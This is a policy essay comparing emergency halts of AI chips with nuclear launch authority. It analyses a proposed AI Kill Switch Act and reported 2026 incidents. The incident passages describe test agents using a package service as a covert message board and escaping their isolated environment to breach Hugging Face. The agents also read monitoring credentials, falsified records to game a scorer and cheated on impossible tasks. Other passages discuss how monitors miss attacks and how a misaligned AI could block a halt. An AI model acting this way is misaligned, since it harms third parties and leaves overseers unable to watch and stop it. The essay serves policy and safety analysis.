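The secretary could act only after determining that a covered incident "has occurred". Such incidents include unintended conduct by an AI system that kills at least ten people or does at least $100 million in damage. They also include some warning signs, such as a system sabotaging an order to shut it down or hiding its actions from a monitor, so the secretary wouldn't always have to wait for serious harm.

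But the bill gives the secretary no explicit power to act on a small chance of disaster. A secretary who saw a 5 percent chance that a system had escaped control could hardly determine that it had. If a missed halt were 99 times worse than a false one, the cost-of-error rule would favor a halt, but the bill probably wouldn't allow one. When writing rules on what companies must be able to do, the secretary would have to consider the risk of disrupting critical infrastructure. The section on emergency orders doesn't repeat this requirement. It mentions only what is proportionate to the incident, which could leave out most of the harm a false halt would do.

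The duty to consult could also slow an order without making it much safer. The bill makes no exception for an adviser who can't be reached. If the secretary and both advisers each had a 90 percent chance of being reached in time, all three would be reached in only 73 percent of emergencies. Deputies and duty officers would improve those odds. The advisers might talk the secretary out of a mistake, but they couldn't block the order.

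In Reason's *'AI Kill Switch Act' Won't Stop Rogue AI* (2026), Adam Thierer of the R Street Institute, a think tank that favors free markets, calls it "very unlikely" that the government could use such a law immediately against a cyber intrusion. He thinks officials are far more likely to misuse it. He also fears that companies would do only what the law required and stop competing on safety.

The bill's deadlines support his doubts about speed. A company would have up to 15 days after learning of an incident to report it. OpenAI says its agents took about a day to get from the first detectable warning to the break-in at Hugging Face. Unless someone called sooner, the secretary might not learn of a similar attack until two weeks after it ended.

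Such an attack might not even count as a covered incident. Broadband Breakfast's *Rep. Ted Lieu Carries an AI Kill Switch Bill* (2026) notes that the Hugging Face breach began inside an internal test with an unreleased model, whereas the bill covers incidents "outside of red-teaming or other structured testing". A secretary could argue that the attack was no longer part of the test once it reached another company's computers. It would be better to settle this in the bill's text before the next emergency.

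Thierer's prediction of misuse is harder to assess because nobody has held this power. The bill's supporters have a reasonable answer to his broader case. In a statement published by Rep. Ted Lieu's office, one supporter said that no law guarantees that companies can shut down their most powerful systems. The duty to maintain that ability would be useful even if the secretary never issued an order, since the company will usually notice the problem first.

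### Review afterward or certification beforehand

A company would have 48 hours to ask the secretary to reconsider an order, but the order would stay in force. The secretary would have five days to answer, and silence would count as a refusal. The company would also have 60 days after receiving the order to ask the federal appeals court in Washington, D.C., to review it. The bill sets no deadline for the court.

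Betts and Waxman's proposal would require certification before a nuclear first strike, which makes sense because no later review could undo a launch. But an authority can switch halted chips back on, so it makes more sense to halt them first and review the decision afterward.

Later review still can't undo all the harm from a false halt. If a company petitioned immediately and the secretary took the full five days, a false halt could last most of a week. A hospital that depended on the system might have lost patients by then. The first reviewer would be the same official who ordered the halt. Only the company could appeal, although its customers might suffer more from the halt.

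Some certification could come before a halt without causing much delay. A digital signature can show within seconds that the order came from the secretary's key. A legal check takes longer. An hour's delay would have done little harm in the Hugging Face case, where the warning came a day ahead, but it could be disastrous if agents were spreading from one data center to another within minutes. A sensible compromise would be to authenticate every order before it takes effect and have an independent official review the reasons within hours. The bill does not provide for that review.

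Sastry and colleagues recommend several safeguards for any government control over computing power, including judicial review, inspectors general within the regulator and public reports. The Kill Switch Act provides for judicial review and a report to Congress after each order. Under the Act, freedom-of-information requests would not cover the nonpublic information that companies submit. This would protect trade secrets but make it harder for outsiders to learn how often the secretary had been wrong.

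On November 26, 2026, the bill was still in the House Homeland Security Committee. Lieu, whom House Democrats had just elected as their caucus chair, wanted Congress to pass it before the session ended on January 3. If it doesn't, the sponsors will have to reintroduce the bill.

Its prospects may improve after that. Democrats won majorities in both chambers in November, and Moran became a co-chair of a new AI Safety and Innovation Caucus (Lau, Frame and colleagues, *November 2026 US Tech Policy Roundup*, 2026). The law firm Crowell & Moring sees support for mandatory kill switches in both parties, but cautions that divided government makes the timing and scope of any law uncertain (*Priorities And Prospects For AI Legislation In The New Congress*, 2026). Rep. Ted Lieu's office acknowledges in *House lawmakers introduce bipartisan AI 'kill switch' bill following OpenAI cyber incident* (2026)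 that the Trump administration has argued heavy restrictions could make American AI less competitive.

### Advance authority for site operators

An authority could approve in advance that somebody at a data center may stop the chips there if the central keyholders are out of reach, much as Eisenhower let some commanders use nuclear weapons if they couldn't reach the president. The Kill Switch Act has no such provision. Applying this idea to a hardware halt is mainly an extrapolation from nuclear practice, though parts of it have precedents in the AI industry.

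OpenAI's 30-minute rule for pausing suspicious agents is one precedent. Some companies that buy AI services also want the power to stop them, according to Nikki Bhargava, a technology lawyer at Reed Smith, in TechTarget's *AI Kill Switch Act raises questions for CIOs*. She advises companies to decide in advance when and how far to use that power, so that they don't cripple the technology they paid for. These powers cover an organization's own systems or a service it buys, so an operator who stopped a customer's chips would be going further.

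Advance authority is much less dangerous for chips than for nuclear weapons, because each mistake would be local and usually reversible. Suppose 200 sites of equal size each have a 1 percent chance of shutting down because of a false alarm. On average, two would shut down, taking 1 percent of the total computing power offline while the halt lasted. The danger is again that one deception could fool every site. An attacker could cut the sites off from the central keyholders, which would bring the advance authority into effect, and then send all 200 the same convincing alarm.

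Operators might also be too slow to act, since they lose money whenever their chips are idle. Sastry and colleagues would prefer that cloud companies follow government rules on when to restrict access, because the companies have a financial incentive to grant too much. Advance authority should therefore probably be a duty to halt in specified circumstances, since a mere permission would leave the operator free to wait. The conditions could include a confirmed intrusion and a failed attempt to reach the keyholders by two separate routes, and the authority could lapse once someone reached them.

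### Small halts by one person

The cost-of-error rule also supports letting one person order a small halt. If stopping a single cluster costs a thousandth as much as stopping every chip, it is worth doing on much weaker evidence, provided the suspected problem is in that cluster. If any one of the five keyholders could order it, about one false alarm in 20 would stop a cluster, an error rate that would be intolerable for a halt of every chip in the country. Similarly, one missile crew can block another crew's lone launch vote, but a prompt launch takes two crews.

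Two published proposals support parts of a scale on which one person could stop a cluster, two people a data center and three people everything, but neither sets out such a scale. *Technical Options for Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees* allows for different numbers of signatures for different kinds of update. The Kill Switch Act favors graduated measures, from slowing a system to shutting it down, but leaves the decision to the secretary in every case.

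Such a scale would need a limit on repeated halts, or one person could stop the whole country's chips one cluster at a time. It would also have to account for what the chips are used for, because stopping a small cluster that runs a hospital's systems could do more harm than stopping a large one that is training a model.

### Stricter rules for restarting

The cost-of-error rule also applies to restarting the chips. If a 1 percent chance of a real emergency justified the halt, the authority should restart them only when that chance has fallen below 1 percent. It would have to be more than 99 percent sure that the danger had passed or had never existed.

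Restarting should arguably require more signatures than halting, because whoever lost control of the chips in a halt has a strong motive to forge the order that turns them back on. With the earlier numbers, a deception would produce a false restart about once in 1,000 attempts under a 2-of-5 rule, but five times in 100 million under a 4-of-5 rule. Requiring extra signatures would do less harm for a restart than for a halt, because restarting is seldom urgent. If the holders failed to gather four signatures one day, they could try again the next.

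A strict restart rule could turn a false halt into a long one. If four of five people must agree to a restart, any two could keep the chips off indefinitely, whether from caution or to extract concessions. Aarne and Petrie let fewer approvers extend existing rules than write new ones because of a similar hostage problem.

One way to limit the power of two keyholders to halt the chips would be to let every halt expire after, say, 24 hours unless more keyholders signed an extension. A false halt would then end at the deadline. But if an attacker could keep the other keyholders from signing, a genuine halt would end too, and the chips would restart during the emergency. It seems safer to have people outside the original group review the halt at the deadline, with the chips staying off until the reviewers or the keyholders approve a restart.

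The authority could also restart the chips in stages. Those serving hospitals and power systems could come back first, running an earlier version of the AI system if there was any doubt about the current one. The Kill Switch Act mentions moving services to a backup or an earlier version, but as a measure during an incident, not a step towards a restart. Engineers might also need to run a few isolated chips, since some faults appear only while a system is working. NORAD kept its computers running for the same reason in June 1980.

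The Kill Switch Act doesn't specify when an emergency order ends, what a company must prove before it restarts a system, or who has to agree.

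## Where does the nuclear comparison fail for AI chips?

A rule about how many people must agree to a halt is useful only if those people learn of the emergency in time and control the chips involved. US nuclear command has satellites that detect missile launches and a military that holds every US nuclear weapon, but governments and AI companies have no comparable warning system for AI emergencies and do not hold all the chips. The comparison is also weaker than it looks because the two cases differ in who the adversary is, what the order is for, and whether anyone can practice it.

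### Who holds the chips

The US military has about 3,700 nuclear warheads, according to the Federation of American Scientists. It accounts for and guards every one. There are millions of AI chips, and nobody has a complete count. Private companies own most of these chips and keep them in many countries.

A nuclear launch order goes from the president to crews who must obey it if it is lawful. No similar chain of command connects a government to AI chips. A developer in one country can rent chips from a cloud company in a second country, which may run them in a third. Authority to halt the chips is therefore split among many companies and governments. Each company can stop its own machines, and each government can give orders to companies on its territory.

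Even with a short chain, a shutdown can miss copies of a model. Axios points out that a powerful AI system runs on many computers, so it can't be stopped by unplugging one machine. After the Hugging Face attack, OpenAI set out to shut down every copy of the family of internal models that had driven it. Staff reported the job done by July 23, 2026, then found another copy and shut it down on July 29. OpenAI had missed that copy even though it was looking for its own models on its own machines.

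The attack also spread to computers that OpenAI didn't control. The agents installed a script on Hugging Face's servers, and the script checked for new commands every five seconds. Halting OpenAI's chips would have stopped the agents from writing more commands, but the script would have kept running until Hugging Face removed it.

Governments would have trouble even finding all the chips. Ansari notes that cloud companies already keep billing records that show roughly what their customers' chips are doing. But each company has records only for its own customers, and these don't cover chips that developers run themselves. A customer turned away by one provider can split its work among several others.

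AI Frontiers' *Nuclear Non-Proliferation Is the Wrong Framework for AI Governance* (2025) makes a related objection. It concerns the spread of nuclear weapons rather than launch orders, but part of it applies here. Nuclear weapons need plutonium or enriched uranium, which governments can guard. AI has no equivalent ingredient. Chips come closest, but smugglers have reportedly moved large numbers of advanced Nvidia chips into China despite export controls. Trained models are software, so anyone with a copy can make more.

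A defender of the comparison could answer that engineers invented permissive action links (PALs) for weapons the United States didn't fully control, such as those on allied airfields. The lock mattered because it stayed with the weapon no matter who held it, and a license check built into a chip at the factory would stay with the chip in the same way. One Taiwanese company, TSMC, makes most of the world's advanced chips, so few manufacturers would have to agree to add the check.

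This answers the point about smuggling well, because a smuggled chip would still need licenses. It doesn't help with the millions of chips that companies have already bought without such a check. It also depends on TSMC's dominance, which AI Frontiers expects to be temporary. Kennedy could order PALs for weapons his own government owned, but a government that wanted locks on AI chips would have to impose them on companies and their foreign customers.

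### Who noticed the Hugging Face attack

Satellites can detect a missile launch by its heat, but a misbehaving AI agent gives no such clear signal, especially during a test in which it is supposed to hack something.

In July 2026, OpenAI was running a test of this kind called ExploitGym, which measures whether a model can break into software through a known vulnerability. The agents worked in an isolated environment with some safeguards turned off. They were not supposed to have internet access, but they could fetch software packages through a service called Artifactory. They used Artifactory to leave messages for one another, and then found a previously unknown flaw in it that let them reach the internet.

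*Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026), by the AI evaluation nonprofit METR, found that about 1,200 agents used the main message board and about 700 joined the attack. Many of the agents had impossible tasks, so they looked for ways to cheat. OpenAI says they were hunting for the answers, while METR concluded that they were mainly trying to find out how the automatic scorer worked.

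OpenAI's report makes it possible to reconstruct most of what people noticed and did:

| Date in 2026 | What people noticed | What they did |
|---|---|---|
| Late May | An OpenAI team saw an agent using a message board, and cases of forbidden internet access | OpenAI reports no stop |
| June 27 | A security tool detected scanning inside the research network, and responders traced it to ExploitGym | On-call staff advised that the test didn't need to stop |
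| July 5 | Responders found that agents had taken administrator control of Artifactory | They took it offline and canceled the agents' credentials |
| By July 13 | Hugging Face detected an intruder | It cut off the intruder's access |
| July 19 | A security tool raised an alert at 12:03 UTC | Responders began stopping the tests at 17:37 |
| July 20 | OpenAI found Hugging Face credentials among files its agents had stored elsewhere | It blocked ExploitGym completely |

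METR did not examine OpenAI's response, so this account of the company's decisions comes from the company itself. Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (2026) interprets the account as an admission that OpenAI missed several warnings and failed to act on others.

The best chance to prevent the attack was probably on June 27, two weeks before it began. Responders knew that agents were using Artifactory as a message board and as a route into other parts of the network. OpenAI doesn't explain why the on-call staff saw no need to stop. They may have thought that an agent taking a hacking test was bound to do some hacking. In 1979, American officers briefly mistook a simulation for a Soviet attack, and OpenAI's staff may have made the opposite mistake by treating real hacking as part of a test.

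Faster authorization wouldn't have helped on June 27, because the people on call had considered a stop and advised against it. It is less clear who had the final say. OpenAI plans to "clarify decision rights" for pausing or ending dangerous activity, which suggests those rights had been vague.

It also would not have helped during the attack itself. The agents first extracted secrets from Hugging Face's production systems early on July 11, and nobody at OpenAI knew. Many of the agents' runs ended early on July 12, but METR doesn't know why. Dubach, a blogger who summarized Hugging Face's own account, reports that the company cut off access on July 13. The Record's *OpenAI models behind breach of Hugging Face systems, companies say* makes clear that Hugging Face did not know who was attacking it when it did so.

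Hugging Face announced the break-in on July 16. The next day OpenAI, a worried customer, asked whether the intruder had taken any of its data. OpenAI took three more days to find evidence that its own agents were probably responsible, and by then the attack had been over for a week.

A quicker decision could have limited the damage on July 19, when agents were attacking OpenAI's own systems. More than five and a half hours passed between the alert and the first stops. In that time, agents read 956 passwords, keys and other secrets from a protected store, took control of an underlying machine and created an administrator account. OpenAI now aims to notify staff within 30 minutes of detecting a severe problem. Even if staff then took the full 30 minutes allowed for ruling out a false alarm, they would have paused the tests by about 13:00, before the agents reached the secrets at 14:43. This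 assumes staff could have identified which tests to pause that quickly.

In the other case from that summer, OpenAI's agents gained access in June 2026 to a portal for Medicare, the US government's health insurance program for older people. OpenAI didn't learn of this until August. No authorization procedure, however fast, could have helped before then, because nobody knew there was a reason to consider a halt.

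A defender of the nuclear comparison could argue that both cases show the need for a proper warning system like nuclear command's. US officers check satellites against radars and bring the relevant people into one conference. In July, Hugging Face had records of the attack and OpenAI had records of the attackers, but the companies didn't match them until July 20. The link was soon apparent once they did, because some of the credentials OpenAI found were ones Hugging Face had already replaced, and Hugging Face's investigators had come across the network name of OpenAI's Artifactory.

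This argument is persuasive, and an earlier conversation might have saved several days. But it supports copying how nuclear command collects and compares warnings, not copying sole authority, which exists to save minutes at a later stage.

### An adversary on the chips

Nuclear command is mostly designed to resist outside enemies, who might bomb its headquarters, forge an order or steal a weapon. Unlike a missile, a misaligned AI (one that pursues aims its developers didn't intend) might itself try to prevent a halt. It might be running on the chips being halted, or have access to the networks that carry the order.

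Ma and Forzani explain why ordinary computer security is poorly suited to AI agents. It assumes that an accountable person started every program, so it gives the program that person's permissions. An AI agent can have all of an honest user's permissions and still do something the user didn't want. They therefore describe the agent as an insider threat, and want to put the means of slowing it in hardware that no software can reach. Their design assumes that neither the AI nor a person with physical access can alter that hardware, which is a strong assumption if the chip's owner is hostile.

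The concern has some basis in the July incident, when OpenAI's agents read secrets that included credentials belonging to the company's security monitoring tool. OpenAI now advises defenders to assume that models may try to attack "the control environment itself".

Agents also looked for ways to falsify the records of their own actions. METR found small falsifications in about 7 percent of the transcripts it evaluated. OpenAI says that none of the attempts it observed affected the logs shown to its graders and monitors. The two findings are hard to reconcile unless they concern different records.

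This falls well short of an AI trying to avoid shutdown. The agents were trying to pass a test, and they falsified records because they wrongly expected the scorer to check how they had got their answers. OpenAI found little evidence that they tried to deceive human reviewers, and it describes no attempt to resist the shutdowns. But an AI that did try to resist could use the same abilities.

Automated monitors may not detect misbehavior in time. According to Axios, Anthropic tested its monitoring on 40 simulated attacks, running each one ten times. The monitors caught eight of the attacks in every trial, missed 20 in every trial and caught the other 12 only sometimes. People had designed these attacks to be difficult, so ordinary misbehavior may be easier to catch. Still, keyholders who relied on such a monitor to alert them might never learn of an attack.

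The best reply to the objection about insiders is that nuclear command does guard against them. The two-person rule exists because one officer might be disloyal or deranged. Its principle that nobody should be able to act alone applies quite well to AI.

Using a second copy of a model to check the first is a much weaker safeguard than using a second officer, because copies of one model are likely to share its mistakes and aims. A disloyal officer also has to find an accomplice and risk exposure each time he approaches somebody. In the Hugging Face case, about 700 agents were working together within three days of the first message on the board, and two models accounted for all of the agents in the attack.

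An AI that could interfere with network traffic might block a stop command, but if its chips needed license renewals to run, blocking those renewals would shut it down. To keep running, it would need to influence the system that signs the licenses or the people who decide when to stop signing. This is a reason to keep the signing system off any computer the AI can reach.

### What the order is for

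The purpose of nuclear launch authority is to deter attack, so it has succeeded if nobody ever uses it. Deterrence requires an enemy to believe that the United States could retaliate even after losing its capital.

Unlike a nuclear deterrent, an emergency halt doesn't need to threaten anyone. It is useful because it stops chips, whether or not anyone outside the data center knows it exists. In a license design, the ability to order a halt doesn't even need to survive an attack on the authority, which would need backups only to prevent false halts.

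Another difference, according to AI Frontiers, is that a country with a single old nuclear weapon has far more influence than a country with none, whereas the military and economic value of AI increases gradually with its performance. If that is right, a country that stopped its chips for a day would lose roughly a day's work but would not be disarmed.

A rival government might not see a halt as harmless, however, and would ask who could stop whose chips. Ansari lists concerns about sovereignty among the main threats to controlling AI through hardware. The US government gave other countries a reason for such concerns in June 2026, when it ordered Anthropic to cut off all foreign nationals, including the company's own employees, from its two newest models, Claude Fable 5 and Claude Mythos 5. The order used export-control law and required no special hardware, but it showed that Washington was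 willing to deny foreigners an American AI system without notice.

Control over the chips themselves would be more worrying. A country that lost access to an American model could switch to another one, but without its accelerators it would have nothing to run the other model on. In a dispute over trade or territory, the power to withhold licenses would look a lot like a weapon, even if its owner had designed it for emergencies.

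The second fear is that a government that halted its own chips while a rival's kept running might fall behind. AI Frontiers regards superintelligence, AI far more capable than people, as an unproven idea, but accepts that such a breakthrough might give its creator a lasting lead. Officials who believed in such a breakthrough would hesitate to halt first, much as a nuclear power would hesitate to take its missiles off alert while its enemy's stayed ready. They might also wonder whether a rival had caused the alarm to make them stop.

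How well the comparison holds depends on how far the halt reaches. Deterrence plays no part when a company stops its own runaway agents. The strategic problems start to resemble those of nuclear weapons when one state can stop another's chips, or will stop its own only if a rival does the same. A domestic system could avoid most of these problems if its keys could not stop chips abroad, but then it could not stop an emergency there.

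### Stops and restarts in 2026

Unlike a nuclear strike, a halt of AI chips can be rehearsed in full. A company can stop a real cluster of accelerators at a quiet time, time the shutdown, and switch the chips back on. It can also change its mind after a real halt. Several stops in 2026 show how this works in practice, although none was a remote hardware halt.

The suspension of Fable 5 is the clearest example. Anthropic released the model on June 9. Anthropic's *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* (2026) records that the government's order arrived at 5:21 p.m. Eastern time on June 12 and didn't give specific details of the danger. The order was aimed at foreign nationals, but Anthropic had no reliable way to tell immediately which users they were, so it disabled both models for everybody.

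Anthropic's *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026) explains that the government acted after seeing a report by Amazon researchers, who had got around the model's safeguards and used it to find software vulnerabilities. In one case, the model also produced code showing how to exploit a vulnerability. Anthropic then tested other models, including much weaker ones that remained on sale, and found that every model it tried could produce the same demonstration.

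By this account, the suspension was close to a false halt. Anthropic had an obvious interest in concluding this, but the Center for AI Standards and Innovation, a testing unit in the Commerce Department, also judged both the old and new safeguards extremely strong. Anthropic complains that there is no agreed standard for how serious such a bypass must be before a government acts. Nuclear command at least grades its warnings by confidence.

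Stopping was much quicker than restarting. On June 26, the government let Anthropic restore Mythos 5 to a set of US organizations. It lifted the controls on June 30, and Fable 5 returned on July 1, 19 days after the order. By then Anthropic had trained a new filter that blocks the Amazon technique in more than 99 percent of cases but also refuses more harmless requests. *Anthropic's Fable 5 shutdown ends with tougher safeguards and federal approval* (Jacobs) describes direct talks between Anthropic's executives and federal agencies. The restart was partly a negotiation, and its length would have been hard to predict under any voting rule.

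Because a halt is easy to undo, it is also easy to end before anybody understands what went wrong. OpenAI, for example, restarted too soon in July. Its responders took Artifactory offline on July 5, after finding that agents had seized control of it. They fixed the flaws they knew about, rebuilt the service and let cybersecurity tests resume on July 7. At 00:06 UTC on July 8, agents were on the internet again. The leaders of the incident response hadn't yet grasped the importance of the message board, so they had repaired the software without dealing with the agents' behavior.

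OpenAI's later stops lasted longer. On July 25, it ended all training and use of the model that had led the attack and of models derived from it. It now decides case by case which work can resume, under tighter restrictions. In August, OpenAI announced that it had paused one type of training for its latest models for two weeks. It also delayed its largest planned training run until August 28. After an agent in a training run got around network controls on September 20, OpenAI said it would pause other work in which its most capable models used tools.

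In all these cases, a cooperative company stopped its own systems with ordinary software. Anthropic cut off users from two models while its other models stayed available, and OpenAI stopped jobs on machines it already controlled. These cases show that a company can obey an order quickly and restore a system afterward, but not that anyone could stop chips whose owner refused or an AI that resisted being stopped.

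The existing tools for stopping AI agents are basic. OpenAI started building a company-wide tool only after the attack. It would find and halt tests by the type of work or agent. OpenAI is also working on a way to end a test automatically if the people on call don't respond. Salesforce's MuleSoft already sells an "Agent Kill Switch" that can stop a single request, one agent or a customer's whole account by blocking the agents' credentials. Companies can try tools like these on live systems today.

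The armed forces arguably have far more practice with nuclear launch procedures than anyone has with halting AI chips through hardware. Missile crews drill with training codes, and the military test-fires real missiles without live warheads, so it rehearses nearly everything except the explosion. A hardware halt would be easier to rehearse completely, but the first full rehearsal has to wait for chips that have the mechanism.
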